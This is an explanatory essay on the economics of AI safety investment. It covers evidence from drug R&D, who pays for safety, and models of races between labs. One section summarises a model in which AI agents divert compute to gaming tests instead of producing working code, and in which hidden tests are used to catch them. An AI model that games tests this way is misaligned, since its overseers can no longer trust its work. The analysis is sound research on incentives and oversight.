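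The lower figure is closer to what most other research has found. Dubois and colleagues put the typical elasticity for new drug products at around 0.5, and cite one study in which a 1 percent rise in drug prices led to 0.58 percent more research spending. An elasticity below 1 is the better estimate of how revenue affects the number of new drugs.

### When Medicare began to pay for prescriptions

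Until 2006, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, did not cover most prescriptions filled outside hospital. Medicare Part D, which became law in December 2003, added this coverage. It enlarged the paying market for drugs used mainly by older people much more than the market for drugs used mainly by younger people.

Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood compared drug classes before and after Medicare Part D, first in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* and then in a 2013 article. Research increased more in classes where Medicare patients made up more of the market. The effect was stronger in "protected classes", such as cancer and HIV drugs, where insurers had to cover most of the available treatments, according to a passage from the 2013 article quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Innovation Pharmaceuticals* (2017).

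According to Dubois and colleagues, Blume-Kohout and Sood's estimate amounts to 2.8 percent more early-stage clinical trials for each 1 percent of market growth. That is not directly comparable with 0.23, because many trials do not lead to a drug. If companies respond to a larger market by testing less promising candidates, they can run many more trials but produce few additional successful drugs. Part D also raised companies' income immediately, so some of the new trials may have happened because companies had more cash to spend, not because they expected larger profits later.

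Having more patients isn't enough to increase research if the price is low. *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern, 2021) studied the expansion of Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. It found no evidence that research increased, and suggested that Medicaid's low payments for drugs might be the reason.

Early evidence suggests that research also falls when expected revenue falls. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. According to *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development*, companies started about 136 trials a month of drugs already on the market before the act passed and about 84 a month afterward, a drop of 38 percent. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the drop was steeper for small-molecule drugs, such as ordinary pills, whose prices Medicare can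 negotiate sooner after approval.

### Scientific research did not follow

Clinical trials come late in drug development. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, asked whether Part D also affected the earlier science on which new drugs depend. They matched scientific publications to 129 groups of diseases and compared diseases by how much of their market Medicare covered.

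They first confirmed that drug development had responded. A disease with one standard deviation more exposure to Medicare, a moderately large difference, had 20.2 percent more development activity after the change, but only 6.9 percent more publications, an increase they could not distinguish from zero. For Alzheimer's disease, for example, the number of drug candidates entering preclinical testing rose from about 20 to 60, while publications followed the same trend as those on inflammatory skin diseases, which Medicare affected much less.

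Research by companies was the exception. Ten years after the change, corporate publications were up by 22.7 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.8 percent at universities. The corporate increase came from applied work connected to trials and products, while more basic corporate research did not respond.

Byrski and colleagues think companies already had promising drug candidates and began testing them once the market grew. They cite other evidence that the extra trials involved less scientifically novel drugs. The evidence from patents, which companies usually apply for before trials begin, is mixed. Acemoglu and Linn found no significant link between drug patents and the size of the US market, which fits this account, but patents were linked to a broader measure of market size that included Europe and Japan.

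Ten years may be too short for a larger market to influence basic science. Scientists may also respond to something other than sales. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2011) found that research increased on diseases that became more common, and much of that work probably took place at hospitals attached to medical schools. When a disease affects more people, treating it becomes more profitable, but doctors and public funders also have more reason to care about it. Medicare Part D gave existing patients more money for drugs without making disease more common, so it is a better test of how profit affects research.

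### Research with a long wait before sale

Companies seeking profit may also avoid valuable research because it takes too long. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined this in cancer research. To show that a treatment helps people live longer, a company has to follow patients until enough of them have died. This takes longer for early-stage cancer than for late-stage cancer, and a trial of a drug that prevents cancer can take even longer.

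A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and the years a company spends on trials count towards it. If a company files just before its trials start, 4 years of trials leave it 16 years of protected sales, while 14 years of trials leave it 6. A drug that needs the longer trials could therefore be the worse investment even if it would save many more years of life.

Budish and colleagues found less private research on drugs for patient groups whose treatments take longer to reach the market, and judged the value of the resulting lost years of life to be large. Two possible causes are the fixed length of patents and short-termism, in which companies give too little weight to distant profits. Longer patents for slow projects would fix the first problem, but would do less if managers care mostly about the next few years. Budish and colleagues also considered subsidies for neglected research,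 and surrogate endpoints, which are earlier signs of success that let a trial finish without waiting to measure survival.

### What a tenfold larger market would imply

AI companies face much larger changes in their markets than drug companies did in these studies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for instance, rose about twelvefold in a year. If an elasticity stayed constant as a market grew, a tenfold larger market would multiply research output by 10 raised to the power of the elasticity.

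| Elasticity | Nearest medical estimate | Output after the market grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Dubois and colleagues, new drugs and revenue | 1.8 times |
| 1 | Acemoglu and Linn, new drugs and actual use | 10 times |
| 2.8 | Blume-Kohout and Sood, early-stage trials | about 630 times |
| 4 | Acemoglu and Linn, new drugs and potential market | 10,000 times |

The last row cannot be right, because it implies that companies would introduce 100,000 nongeneric drugs every five years in each of Acemoglu and Linn's categories, where they had introduced about ten. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate describes how approvals changed as the population slowly aged. It may hold for a market that grows by a few percent, but it cannot hold for one that grows tenfold, because companies would run out of scientists, trial patients and ideas long before they introduced that many drugs.

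The figure of 1.8 looks more sensible, but it measures the number of drugs, not the money companies spend on them. In Dubois and colleagues' model, companies keep entering a market until no profit is left, so total spending grows as fast as revenue. A tenfold larger market could then attract ten times as much spending but yield less than twice as many drugs. Using the elasticity of 0.25 to predict how an AI company will divide its budget could therefore badly underestimate the change.

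Suppose a lab spends $90 million on capabilities and $10 million on safety, and only the market for capabilities grows tenfold. If safety spending stays the same and capabilities spending grows by a factor of 1.8, safety's share falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. If capabilities spending grows tenfold instead, the share falls to about 1 percent. The medical evidence cannot show which of these is closer to what would happen, or whether safety spending would stay the same.

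A more basic reason not to apply these numbers to AI is that the medical studies compare research on one disease with research on another. None of them compares making drugs more powerful with making them safer. Drug companies must show a regulator that a drug is safe enough before they can sell it, so a larger market also pays for more safety testing. An AI company has the same incentive only where its customers or the law require similar evidence.

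Some patterns should still carry over to AI, because they depend on how companies make decisions rather than on the chemistry of drugs. A lab that expects paying demand for capabilities to grow can shift its research towards them years before the revenue arrives. The Medicaid result suggests that a greater need for safety will attract little research unless someone pays well to meet it.

Work that is nearly ready to sell should expand first. In an AI lab, that could mean turning existing methods into products, including safety methods that customers want. Basic safety research may grow or shrink less as expected profits change, particularly at universities. Part D had no clear effect on medical science there, where scientists were not working for those profits. Inside a lab, though, basic safety research shares compute and staff with projects that may make money within months, and a company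 that discounts distant returns has reason to postpone it even if it expects the work to be valuable.

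## Which AI safety work customers pay for and which they do not

How much a lab can earn from safety work depends largely on who would suffer the harm it prevents. Customers will pay to avoid harm to themselves. They have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and little reason to pay for protection that everyone would get whether they paid or not.

| Who bears the harm | Examples | What a lab earns by preventing it | Where that return stops |
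|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Wrong answers, leaked data, bad advice | Higher prices and more sales | At harm that customers cannot judge before they buy |
| Identifiable outsiders | Fraud and cyberattacks by people misusing a model | Fewer lawsuits and fines, a better reputation | At harm that victims cannot trace to the lab, or for which the law does not make it pay |
| Everyone | A catastrophe caused by an AI system that people can't control | The survival of the company itself | At the value of the company, a tiny part of the total loss |

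In the second row, customers can want less safety. Criminals who pay for a model and use it to break into a bank would prefer weaker safeguards. The bank, which would prefer stronger ones, may never learn which model they used. Labs do sometimes give up sales to protect outsiders. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws. That decision may also have protected the company's reputation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would have given up for outsiders alone.

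Safety work that customers pay for can also provide some protection against catastrophe. Training a coding agent to stay within its instructions protects a customer's files today, and it may help people control a far more powerful system later. That later benefit depends on whether methods that prevent ordinary errors still work on more powerful systems. Customers have no reason to pay for research into the cases where those methods fail.

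### How clients pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the case in the first row of the table. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which directly damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

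The provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on. Each client then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and chooses how much to produce. A client's cost per unit of output is:

cost = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the client's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for any one client's work. The term a covers costs that more safety data can't reduce, b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β determines how quickly those costs fall as data increases. If β is 1, doubling the combined data halves the avoidable costs.

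A client adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves. This gives it a target for the combined level, k + n^ρ:

target = (β × b × A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

In this formula, λ is the price of one example and A measures how strongly the client's profit responds to a change in its unit costs. If the provider's data gets the client partway to the target, the client supplies only the rest.

Competition makes A larger than it would be for the industry as a whole. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one client's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that client as to the whole industry when five clients sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). If β is 1, clients therefore aim for a safety level about 1.5 times as high as the level that maximises the industry's total profit.

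This extra safety is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Consumers also gain when lower costs reduce prices. If their gains are included, the best level of safety in the same example is slightly higher than the level clients choose. That calculation still leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers. But competition doesn't always increase safety, because each additional competitor also leaves every client with fewer sales to cover the cost of safety data.

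### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider earns its return entirely through fees. A safer model saves clients money, and the provider bargains for part of the savings. Suppose further safety training would cost the provider $7 million and save each of five clients $2 million. The industry would gain $3 million overall, but a provider that captures only half of the savings would earn $5 million in fees, $2 million less than it spent. The clients would benefit from paying it more, but they negotiate separately, after the provider has decided how much to spend.

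Clients may make up for the provider's underinvestment by adding their own safety data. As long as they do, their finished systems reach the same safety target however little the provider does. The underinvestment then wastes money without making the systems less safe, because every client pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. With enough clients, the provider may find it profitable to do so much safety work that clients add none, and its spending then determines how safe the systems are.

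In the economic model, providers earn more and invest more in safety when they charge a subscription instead of a fee for each token (a small unit of text that an AI system processes). Unlike a subscription, a per-token fee raises a client's cost of producing more.

Tsoy's formulas also imply that safety spending grows more slowly than the market. If β is 1 and the number of consumers grows tenfold, a client's target rises only about 3.2 times, because each further example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. Safety data then costs a smaller share of revenue. The avoidable accident cost per unit of output could also grow as companies give AI systems more responsible work. If it too grew tenfold, the target would rise tenfold and keep pace with the market. The model has no separate decision about capabilities, so it can't predict how a lab would divide its research budget.

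In an extension of the model, rival providers lower fees by giving clients a better alternative, but safety investment stays the same, provided that switching is costly. A client that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has to do all the extra safety work itself. Its system is generally less safe than one built on a paid model, because nobody has done the shared part of that work.

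### What regulation does in Tsoy's model

A minimum standard for clients' finished systems changes nothing if clients already meet it. A stricter standard makes the systems safer and never reduces the provider's investment. But if compliance costs too much, clients may stop using the model.

Auditing the provider does not always make the finished systems safer. If an auditor requires the provider to do more safety training while clients are still doing some of their own, the clients cut back until the combined level is what it was before. A moderate requirement still helps the industry, because shared training replaces duplicated work. A requirement makes the systems safer only if it exceeds the level they would have reached anyway, and a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

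Larger fines for accidents raise safety investment but lower profits. Well-targeted subsidies raise both, but they cost public money. While clients are still adding safety data, a subsidy makes the systems safer only if it lowers the clients' costs. Once clients stop, the subsidy has to go to the provider. A government could recover part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

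Making the provider legally liable does not always increase safety investment. If the law only moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. Additional liability increases investment if safety data can prevent most of the accidents it covers, but otherwise the extra cost shrinks the market and can reduce investment. In some other models, weak safety rules can backfire, but Tsoy finds no such effect.

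These results assume perfect enforcement and only a small cost advantage to clients from AI. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk. Every incentive in the model starts with a client losing money after an accident, and safety improves because accidents are common enough for a company to learn from data how to prevent them, whereas a catastrophe might leave no one another chance to learn.

### Which buyers ask for safety

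Tsoy assumes that clients know how safe a model is, but real buyers often don't. CNAS examined demand for safety in four markets, drawing on dozens of interviews with companies, investors, officials and safety experts. Its conclusions are judgements about buyers' incentives, not measurements of what they would pay.

Businesses have relatively strong reasons to want safety. They have to follow regulations, and an operator of critical infrastructure could face lawsuits if an AI system disrupted an essential service. Industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue. Businesses already provide a substantial majority of Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40 percent of its revenue by 2030. If businesses do become the largest source, CNAS thinks labs could compete to show that their models are reliable and that people can understand how they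 work.

But a business has no reason to pay more for a safer model unless it can tell which model is safer. Labs publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, but the cards follow no common format and mainly serve technical readers. CNAS found that a company choosing between AI products would struggle to use the cards to judge the risk in its own work. If two models look equally safe to buyers, the lab that spent more on safety can't recover the cost. Assurance therefore has commercial value of its own, because it can give buyers the evidence they need to pay more for a safer model.

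Caution can also lead businesses to buy nothing. In US Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18 percent of American businesses used AI for any business function. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which may make other businesses more hesitant to use it.

Individual consumers have weaker reasons to pay for safety. A person may worry that a chatbot will leak her bank details but give little thought to whether the same company's models make cyberattacks easier across the economy. Consumer products often earn money by keeping people engaged, which can reward a pleasant answer over a correct one. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) argues that commercial competition puts an engaging user experience ahead of AI's broader effects on society. It counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about one in eight,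 in a collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI that included the work of five dominant AI companies. The count covers only publications, and companies may keep much of their research private.

Governments come closest to representing the people in the last two rows of the table. They are especially cautious about military systems, and they have more reason than any company to care about a national catastrophe. They can write safety requirements into their contracts, and other buyers may then adopt the same requirements. But governments can also ask for less safety, and CNAS gives the example of the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over safeguards against misuse.

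The remaining market is a lab's own use of its models. No outside buyer inspects a model that a lab keeps for itself, and the lab may decide that the model needs fewer safeguards because the public will never have access. Restricting access makes misuse by outsiders less likely, although somebody could still steal or leak the model. It doesn't stop the model from behaving in ways its developers did not intend. AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic's prospectus presents as near, belongs to this market, so it could become very profitable without any customer having demanded that it be safe.

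### When an AI agent wastes its owner's compute

A lab or business that uses AI internally still has one commercial reason to control it, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal wastes expensive compute. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) asks how far this incentive protects everyone else.

In Pinter's model, each firm hands its AI capacity to an agent that splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for example, might spend compute on passing tests instead of writing software that works. The agent's objective includes the firm's profit and a score for the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot directly control how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a shared loss that reduces every firm's output.

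Market prices somewhat limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. If agents divert more, firms can produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. An extra unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, because such work is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper. Since profit is part of the agent's objective, this gives it a reason to stop diverting.

The risk of a common loss weakens this discipline because it lowers expected profit but not the agent's score for passing tests, which makes diversion relatively more attractive. More diversion then raises the risk further. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents in the same economy can end up diverting either about 3 percent or about 87 percent of capacity.

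When Pinter's model allows owners to pay for verification, such as hidden tests that catch code that only appears to work, owners do not necessarily buy too little of it. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets some of the benefit. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. Useful output stays about the same at first, agents divert less, and the risk of a common loss falls. A firm acting alone has too little reason to make this shift because it treats the common risk as fixed.

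The ideal amount of AI capacity is less clear. Firms install too much in Pinter's one-sector economy, but in a two-sector example they install too little in one sector. Expanding that sector draws the other sector's agents back to useful work by making their product scarcer and more valuable. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

To gauge scale, Pinter took values for the main unknowns from twelve responses by four language models. The central values implied that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, and that the yearly chance of a common loss destroying at least 5 percent of output would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Two of the 36 scenarios in the responses implied chances of about 68 and 83 percent. These figures show how Pinter's model behaves under different guesses, and Pinter suggests estimating it next from data on real agents. The discipline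 also requires the firm's profit to be part of the agent's objective. Otherwise, price changes would give the agent no reason to return to useful work.

### Why a richer society might choose more safety

Some theories of economic growth predict that safety's share of research will rise as people become richer. Jones (2016) showed in *Life and Growth* that the value people place on survival may grow faster than their consumption. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year of life is worth at least as much to people after they become richer, because they can live it in more comfort.

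A common way to express this is to write the benefit of a year with consumption c as 5 − 1/c. The value of that year, measured in consumption, is the benefit divided by how much a little more consumption would add to it:

value of a year of life = (5 − 1/c)/(1/c²) = 5c² − c

If c is 1, the year is worth 4 units, or four times the person's annual consumption. If c is 2, it is worth 18 units, or nine times annual consumption, and if c is 10, it is worth 490 units, or 49 times. The number 5 is arbitrary, but the pattern appears whenever the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough. Economists measure how quickly it shrinks with a number θ, which is 2 in the example. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on AI and growth, found that a planner acting for society would tolerate very little risk of extinction if θ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. If θ is 1 or lower, the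 planner accepts much more risk, and faster growth makes the risk more attractive.

Jones's fuller model lets inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technology, much as researchers choose between fields in Acemoglu's theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner developed a related model in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says both models are consistent with the data and describes their outcome as a "pivot to safety", in which a wealthy society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

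Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make a catastrophe less likely overall. The yearly risk may rise at first, but society sooner becomes rich enough to reduce it. If a society faces a 0.2 percent risk every year for 50 years before it invests in safety, its total risk over that period is about 10 percent. If faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.3 percent but halves the wait to 25 years, the total falls to about 7 percent. The argument can fail if policy is extremely poor or if acceleration itself adds enough risk. In a 2025 version, they added that progress can also lead sooner to technical solutions to existing dangers.

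A rich society might want to spend a great deal on AI safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

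### Whether a company would make the same choice

These models describe what a planner would choose for everyone. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2020 online discussion, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that this assumes away most of the problem. He pointed out that by the same reasoning, humanity would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war.

A safety project can be worth thousands of times more to the public than to the company that would pay for it. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the project is worth about $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. A lab worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, would lose all of that value in the catastrophe, so the project is worth $175 million to its shareholders as investors,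 or about one two-thousandth as much. If the project cost $1 billion, a lab considering only its shareholders' investment would reject it.

Customers could in principle make up the difference, since a million American customers would each value the reduction in their own risk at $1,000, or $1 billion in total. But each customer would get the same protection if only the others paid, and her subscription alone would not decide whether the project went ahead. Rising incomes should therefore increase what people pay for AI products that are safer for themselves, but do little for safety that everyone shares. A government can overcome this by taxing people to fund the project or requiring labs to carry it out. Shareholders and employees who care about their own survival can also press for the project, but most of the benefit would still go to people outside the company.

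Growing wealth could even widen the gap. In the example above, doubling everyone's consumption from 1 to 2 multiplies the value of a year of life by 4.5. If the lab's value doubles, the lab has only twice as much to lose, so its willingness to pay for safety falls further behind society's.

Expected wealth also affects labs sooner than it affects the public's demand for safety. People whose consumption is 1 today value a future year with consumption of 10 at 4.9 units of today's consumption, compared with 4 units for a year like the present one. The value reaches 490 units only once they are rich, because giving up some consumption then matters much less to them. A lab, by contrast, can raise money against profits it expects years from now and spend it on capabilities immediately.

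## How a contest to be first changes the split

In a contest, part of the profit goes only to the lab that arrives first, whereas in an ordinary market a lab can profit from a better product even if a rival sold one first. A contest prize is the extra profit a lab expects from arriving first instead of later.

The contest prize, which is the difference in profit between finishing first and finishing second, can be large even in a small market. If a lab expects to earn $100 billion from a new kind of AI by arriving first and $90 billion by arriving second, the prize is $10 billion. In a market half that size where the runner-up earns nothing, the prize is $50 billion. Higher expected profits therefore give labs more reason to hurry only if they widen the gap between first and second place.

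In a contest to be first, finishing a month sooner improves a lab's chance of winning, so a month's delay for safety testing reduces it. Customers may still pay for the testing, but their payments now have to cover the expected profit lost to the delay as well as the cost of the tests.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists first studied such contests as patent races. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models firms that each decide once how much to spend on research. A firm that spends more can expect to finish sooner, but the exact timing is random. Each firm ignores the losses its success would cause its rivals, so it spends more than is best for society. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models firms that can watch each other's progress and adjust. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work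 harder as the gap narrows.

These models of patent races allow for wasted money but not for dangerous inventions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the danger. Each team starts with some level of capability and gives up part of its progress to make its system safer. The team with the most remaining progress wins, and its system avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", but e is also the contest prize, since it is the difference between what a team gets from winning safely and what it gets when another team does.

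Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large, which requires:

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and a prize of 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the prize doubles to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes a race to the bottom in which each firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same.

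### An illustration with two labs

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the prize changes the way labs divide their resources. Two labs each put a share x of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. They win in proportion to their shares, so a lab with 30 percent beats a lab with 10 percent three times out of four. The winner collects a prize V, and its system causes a disaster with probability 0.5 times its own x. A disaster costs each lab 10. If the labs choose x₁ and x₂, the first lab expects:

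payoff = V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − 10 × (0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂²)/(x₁ + x₂)

The last fraction is the chance of disaster, which is the sum of each lab's chance of winning times the risk it would bring. When both labs have the same x, each unit the first lab adds to its share raises its expected prize money by V/(4x) and its expected losses from disaster by 2.5. It stops adding when the two are equal, at x = V/10.

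| Prize | Share for speed | Share for safety | Chance of disaster | Each lab's expected prize | Each lab's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the prize doubles both the risk and the share spent on speed. The labs end up no richer, because the added risk fully offsets each lab's gain from the larger prize.

With a prize of 4, both labs would do better if they agreed to put only 10 percent into speed. The chance of disaster would fall to 5 percent, and each lab's expected payoff would rise from zero to 1.5. But a lab that broke the agreement by moving to 20 percent would raise its expected payoff to about 1.83, while the other lab's would fall to 0.5.

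In this example, the labs would halve their speed shares if the cost of a disaster doubled to 20. If the prize and the cost both doubled, the shares would not change. A lab that becomes more valuable has more to lose as well as more to win, so the effect of higher profits depends on whether the prize or the cost grows faster.

### More firms and more money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

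Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

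Giving every firm more money or compute always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. The risk falls when there are fewer firms than that, because they can spend more on safety as well as capabilities, and rises when there are more. High expected profits can increase or reduce this risk, because they help existing labs raise money but also attract new labs.

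Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote the AGI paper, used a different model and found the opposite effect of adding competitors. The danger begins when there are at least two, and adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Whether more labs mean less safety therefore depends on how a model represents the race. In both models, having a rival at all creates a problem that a single developer would not face.

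### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found conditions in which the size of the catastrophe does not restrain competitors at all. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to release an AGI worth V. Releasing it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest:

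leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

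Suppose the winner takes everything, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A player wants to lead if V is above 12.5, but expects a profit only if V is above 37.5. At a V of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both rush to lead. If D doubles, the value needed for a profit rises to 62.5, but players still start racing at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which players race, seemingly irrationally, despite expecting a loss.

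Sharing the winnings shrinks this range. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent would make both players wait until releasing AGI was worthwhile for the two of them together. A penalty imposed only on the leader could have the same effect, but it would have to equal twice the loss from the catastrophe, and Tan accepts that such a penalty is impossible for global ruin.

In this model, a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival has a reason to race besides money, which is to keep the rival from going first. If it gives itself an 80 percent chance of safety and its rival 70 percent, going first lowers its expected losses by 10 when D is 100. That reduction covers the whole cost of release, so the lab would race for a prize of almost any size.

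The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits faces the same chance of catastrophe as one who leads, because the rival will release its own system anyway. In the two-lab illustration, by contrast, a cautious lab makes disaster less likely whenever it wins. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two players can keep to safe development if they would lose more from misalignment than they would gain by moving first. Those players choose before the race has started, whereas Tan's players assume their opponent will accelerate.

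### When rivals can hold each other back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capabilities advance and shrink at rate β as its rival's capabilities advance.

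The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Racing makes them faster by 1 − g. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when they race:

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race, minus the profit each loses to the other's progress. If the hazard is below this limit, racing pays better than restraint even for the two firms jointly. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing down, the firm would give up its own progress without stopping the rival, so the hazard must be greater before slowing down is worthwhile.

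Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the hazard is always 0.9 above the threshold. The limits are then 0.5 and 1, and the hazard falls between them, so either outcome can last. With a discount rate of 3, each firm's future is worth 0.400 times its starting profit rate if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If α rises to 3, so that capabilities bring in profit faster, the limits become 1 and 1.5. The hazard is then below both, so only racing can last. Multiplying every profit by ten would not change which outcomes can last, because a disaster would also destroy ten times as much.

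Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the same example, a firm that could race forever without its rival noticing would have a future worth 0.417, more than it gets from pacing. In practice a rival notices once the firm releases its new model, so the longer the firm can keep the model internal, the larger the lead it can build before the rival responds. When the hazard is between the limits, pacing lasts only if the rival would notice racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the delay.

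They also found that faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Their model has only two firms and assumes that safety progress happens on its own, so it cannot show whether a race would take money from safety research.

### How much faster a race might run

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three frontier labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capabilities research. If the race ends without any lab causing a catastrophe, each lab keeps its own value as a company and may also win a prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing a year ahead of two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from one third to 55 percent.

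A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a number κ for how strongly the contest rewards a head start, the least it will accept is:

reduction in accumulated hazard = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three labs, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that set one research share for all labs to maximise their combined payoff, only 0.25 percent would be needed to justify a month of delay. Part of the difference is an externality, since each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds, and the rest comes from the contest to be first.

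| Situation | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize three quarters of the industry's value | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
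| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to expected profit because they change only how much of the industry's value depends on winning.

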